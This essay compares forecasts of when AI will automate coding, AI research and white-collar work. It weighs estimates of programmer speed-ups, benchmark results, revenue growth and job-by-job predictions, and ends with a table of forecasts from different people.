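Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He expected the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

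The present speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that it rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but Kokotajlo suspects they overestimate it. His lower bound was 1.04 times, from a METR study that probably underestimated the speed-up. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation requires 8.9 doublings and gives a date in spring 2030. If growth stays exponential, even a huge error about the present speed-up moves the date by only two years.

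Three months later the group moved its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The main reason was METR's report on the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. The speed-up due to AI alone is therefore about

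1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7 times.

Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. With the new figure, the group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

This is a lot to infer from one estimate. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR measured progress with a combined score on many tests, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, progress could have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only 8 per cent. METR also described its figure of 80 per cent as a guess. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so faster progress on them might not mean equally fast progress in deciding which research is worth doing.

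Erdil doubted in 2025 that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, because a researcher's job includes much more than writing code and interpreting results, new ideas need experiments that require chips, and many important improvements work only in very large models. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while computing supply no more than doubled. A 1.7-fold speed-up is well short of that, so it does not refute him.

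But none of Erdil's reasons comes from evolution. Research is a recent human activity, and the simple evolutionary account implies that AI should master all of it early. Erdil has to appeal to shortages of data and chips to explain why the whole job would take much longer than its abstract parts. The evolutionary argument therefore supports a fast start at least as well as a slow finish. It is a better reason to expect delay in jobs that require skilled hands, although automated researchers might shorten that delay by finding better ways to train robots.

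### How the job list has done

Erdil's clearest success is in mathematics. Models now score almost perfectly on FrontierMath and are also producing new results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This account is second-hand and the result is extraordinary, but Erdil's prediction would be well supported without it.

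He was also right about software, at least where a computer can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50 per cent time horizon of years or even decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it gives just under a 30 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Models have advanced much less in research than in mathematics, and people still supply most of the judgement.

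Erdil expected AI to automate fiction writing, music composition and digital art early, because humans developed these skills recently and plenty of examples exist. Image and music generators were already popular when he wrote, so those parts of the prediction were fairly safe. The prediction has so far failed for novels. Two years later, Mowshowitz still judged AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but it fits the idea that models improve fastest when a computer can check the result.

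Forecasts about management are harder to score. Erdil expected that AI would make senior managers much more productive and that people would keep these jobs, partly for legal and social reasons. Robert Wiblin (2026) describes a real shop and a café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, but he treats both businesses as experiments. He considers the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy real work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

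Erdil expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer than the jobs on his early list. Household robots are still too unreliable to count against this. His ranking has therefore done fairly well, but one could also predict much of it from how much data and feedback are available for each job, which better explains AI's trouble with novels.

Even so, Erdil underestimated how soon AI would manage the early tasks. He said in 2025 that he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later.

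Forecasts have moved both earlier and later, however. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that Eli Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. His median for a Superhuman AI Researcher has since moved from about 2030 to 2027.

### What revenue shows

Erdil considered revenue better evidence than mathematics scores because it shows whether AI is doing work that people will pay for. In November 2023, he predicted that leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. By spring 2025, he thought they would reach that level in 2028 or 2029.

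It happened sooner. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, equivalent to $67 billion a year. Demand for chips had not slowed, though he expected it to. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $96 billion, in line with the trend that implied full automation in seven to eight years.

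Fast revenue growth doesn't show that AI can do most jobs, since customers may be paying mainly for help with programming. Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion in OpenAI revenue would hardly change his mind, but $500 billion would change it a lot. Erdil pointed out that people spend trillions of dollars on oil.

Dates extrapolated from revenue also depend heavily on the growth rate. Anthropic's annualised revenue would have to grow about 300-fold to reach Erdil's $20 trillion. That would take about eight years if revenue doubled every year, but only two and a half if it grew tenfold every year. The AI Futures Project says Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but expects growth to slow.

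### The evidence Erdil asked for

Erdil asked to see progress in agency, such as competent play in Pokémon games without a known walkthrough, which would matter more to him than revenue. Besiroglu proposed a similar test, having a model finish an arbitrary game from the online store Steam. The game would have to be a new release with no tutorials, and perhaps no earlier version that people had discussed online.

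By late 2026, models had met part of this standard. METR had measured a rapid rise in the length of software tasks models could complete, and GPT-6 Astra had mastered short, unfamiliar puzzle games. *Slay the Spire 2* comes close to Besiroglu's test, but people had written a lot about the original game. No result so far shows a model finishing a long, thoroughly unfamiliar game.

Erdil might also reject METR's trend, since he told Patel that its tasks were too compact and clearly defined to represent real AI research. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues more broadly that predicting job automation from benchmarks, even realistic ones, is fundamentally flawed. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks avoid some of these problems. They show that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided doubled in seven months. By his own standard, Erdil now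 has good reason to shorten his estimate for software agents, though less reason to expect reliable ones soon. His guess that agency would not be the next ability AI would gain looks doubtful.

### Forecasts of different events

Many forecasts that seem to conflict are about different events. Karpathy said in 2025 that AGI, meaning agents that could work like an employee or an intern, was about a decade away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much more demanding definition, in which AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100.

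| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI automates all remote work | median about 2045; 30% by 2035 |
| Barnett | spring 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year | median 2035 to 2040 |
| Brooks | September 2025 | First profitable humanoid robot with minimal dexterity | after 2035 |
| Karpathy | 2025 | Agents that work like an employee | about 2035 |
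| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Brooks and Lifland could both be right, because an AI that replaces every researcher at Anthropic might still be unable to make a robot hand dexterous for another decade. The two forecasts about white-collar and remote work are much harder to reconcile. Some of the difference may come from what they count as automation. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to do the work, assuming no deliberate slowdown, whereas Erdil's revenue method implies that companies have deployed it across the economy. Building enough data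 centres for that could take years after the first capable model appears.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so its experts may now expect earlier dates. Even after the report, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher next year at a little under 50 per cent in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and worries that some people are overreacting. This disagreement should be fairly easy to settle. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the first step. Erdil's forecast is much harder to test soon, because he put the median 20 years away but also gave early success a substantial chance.
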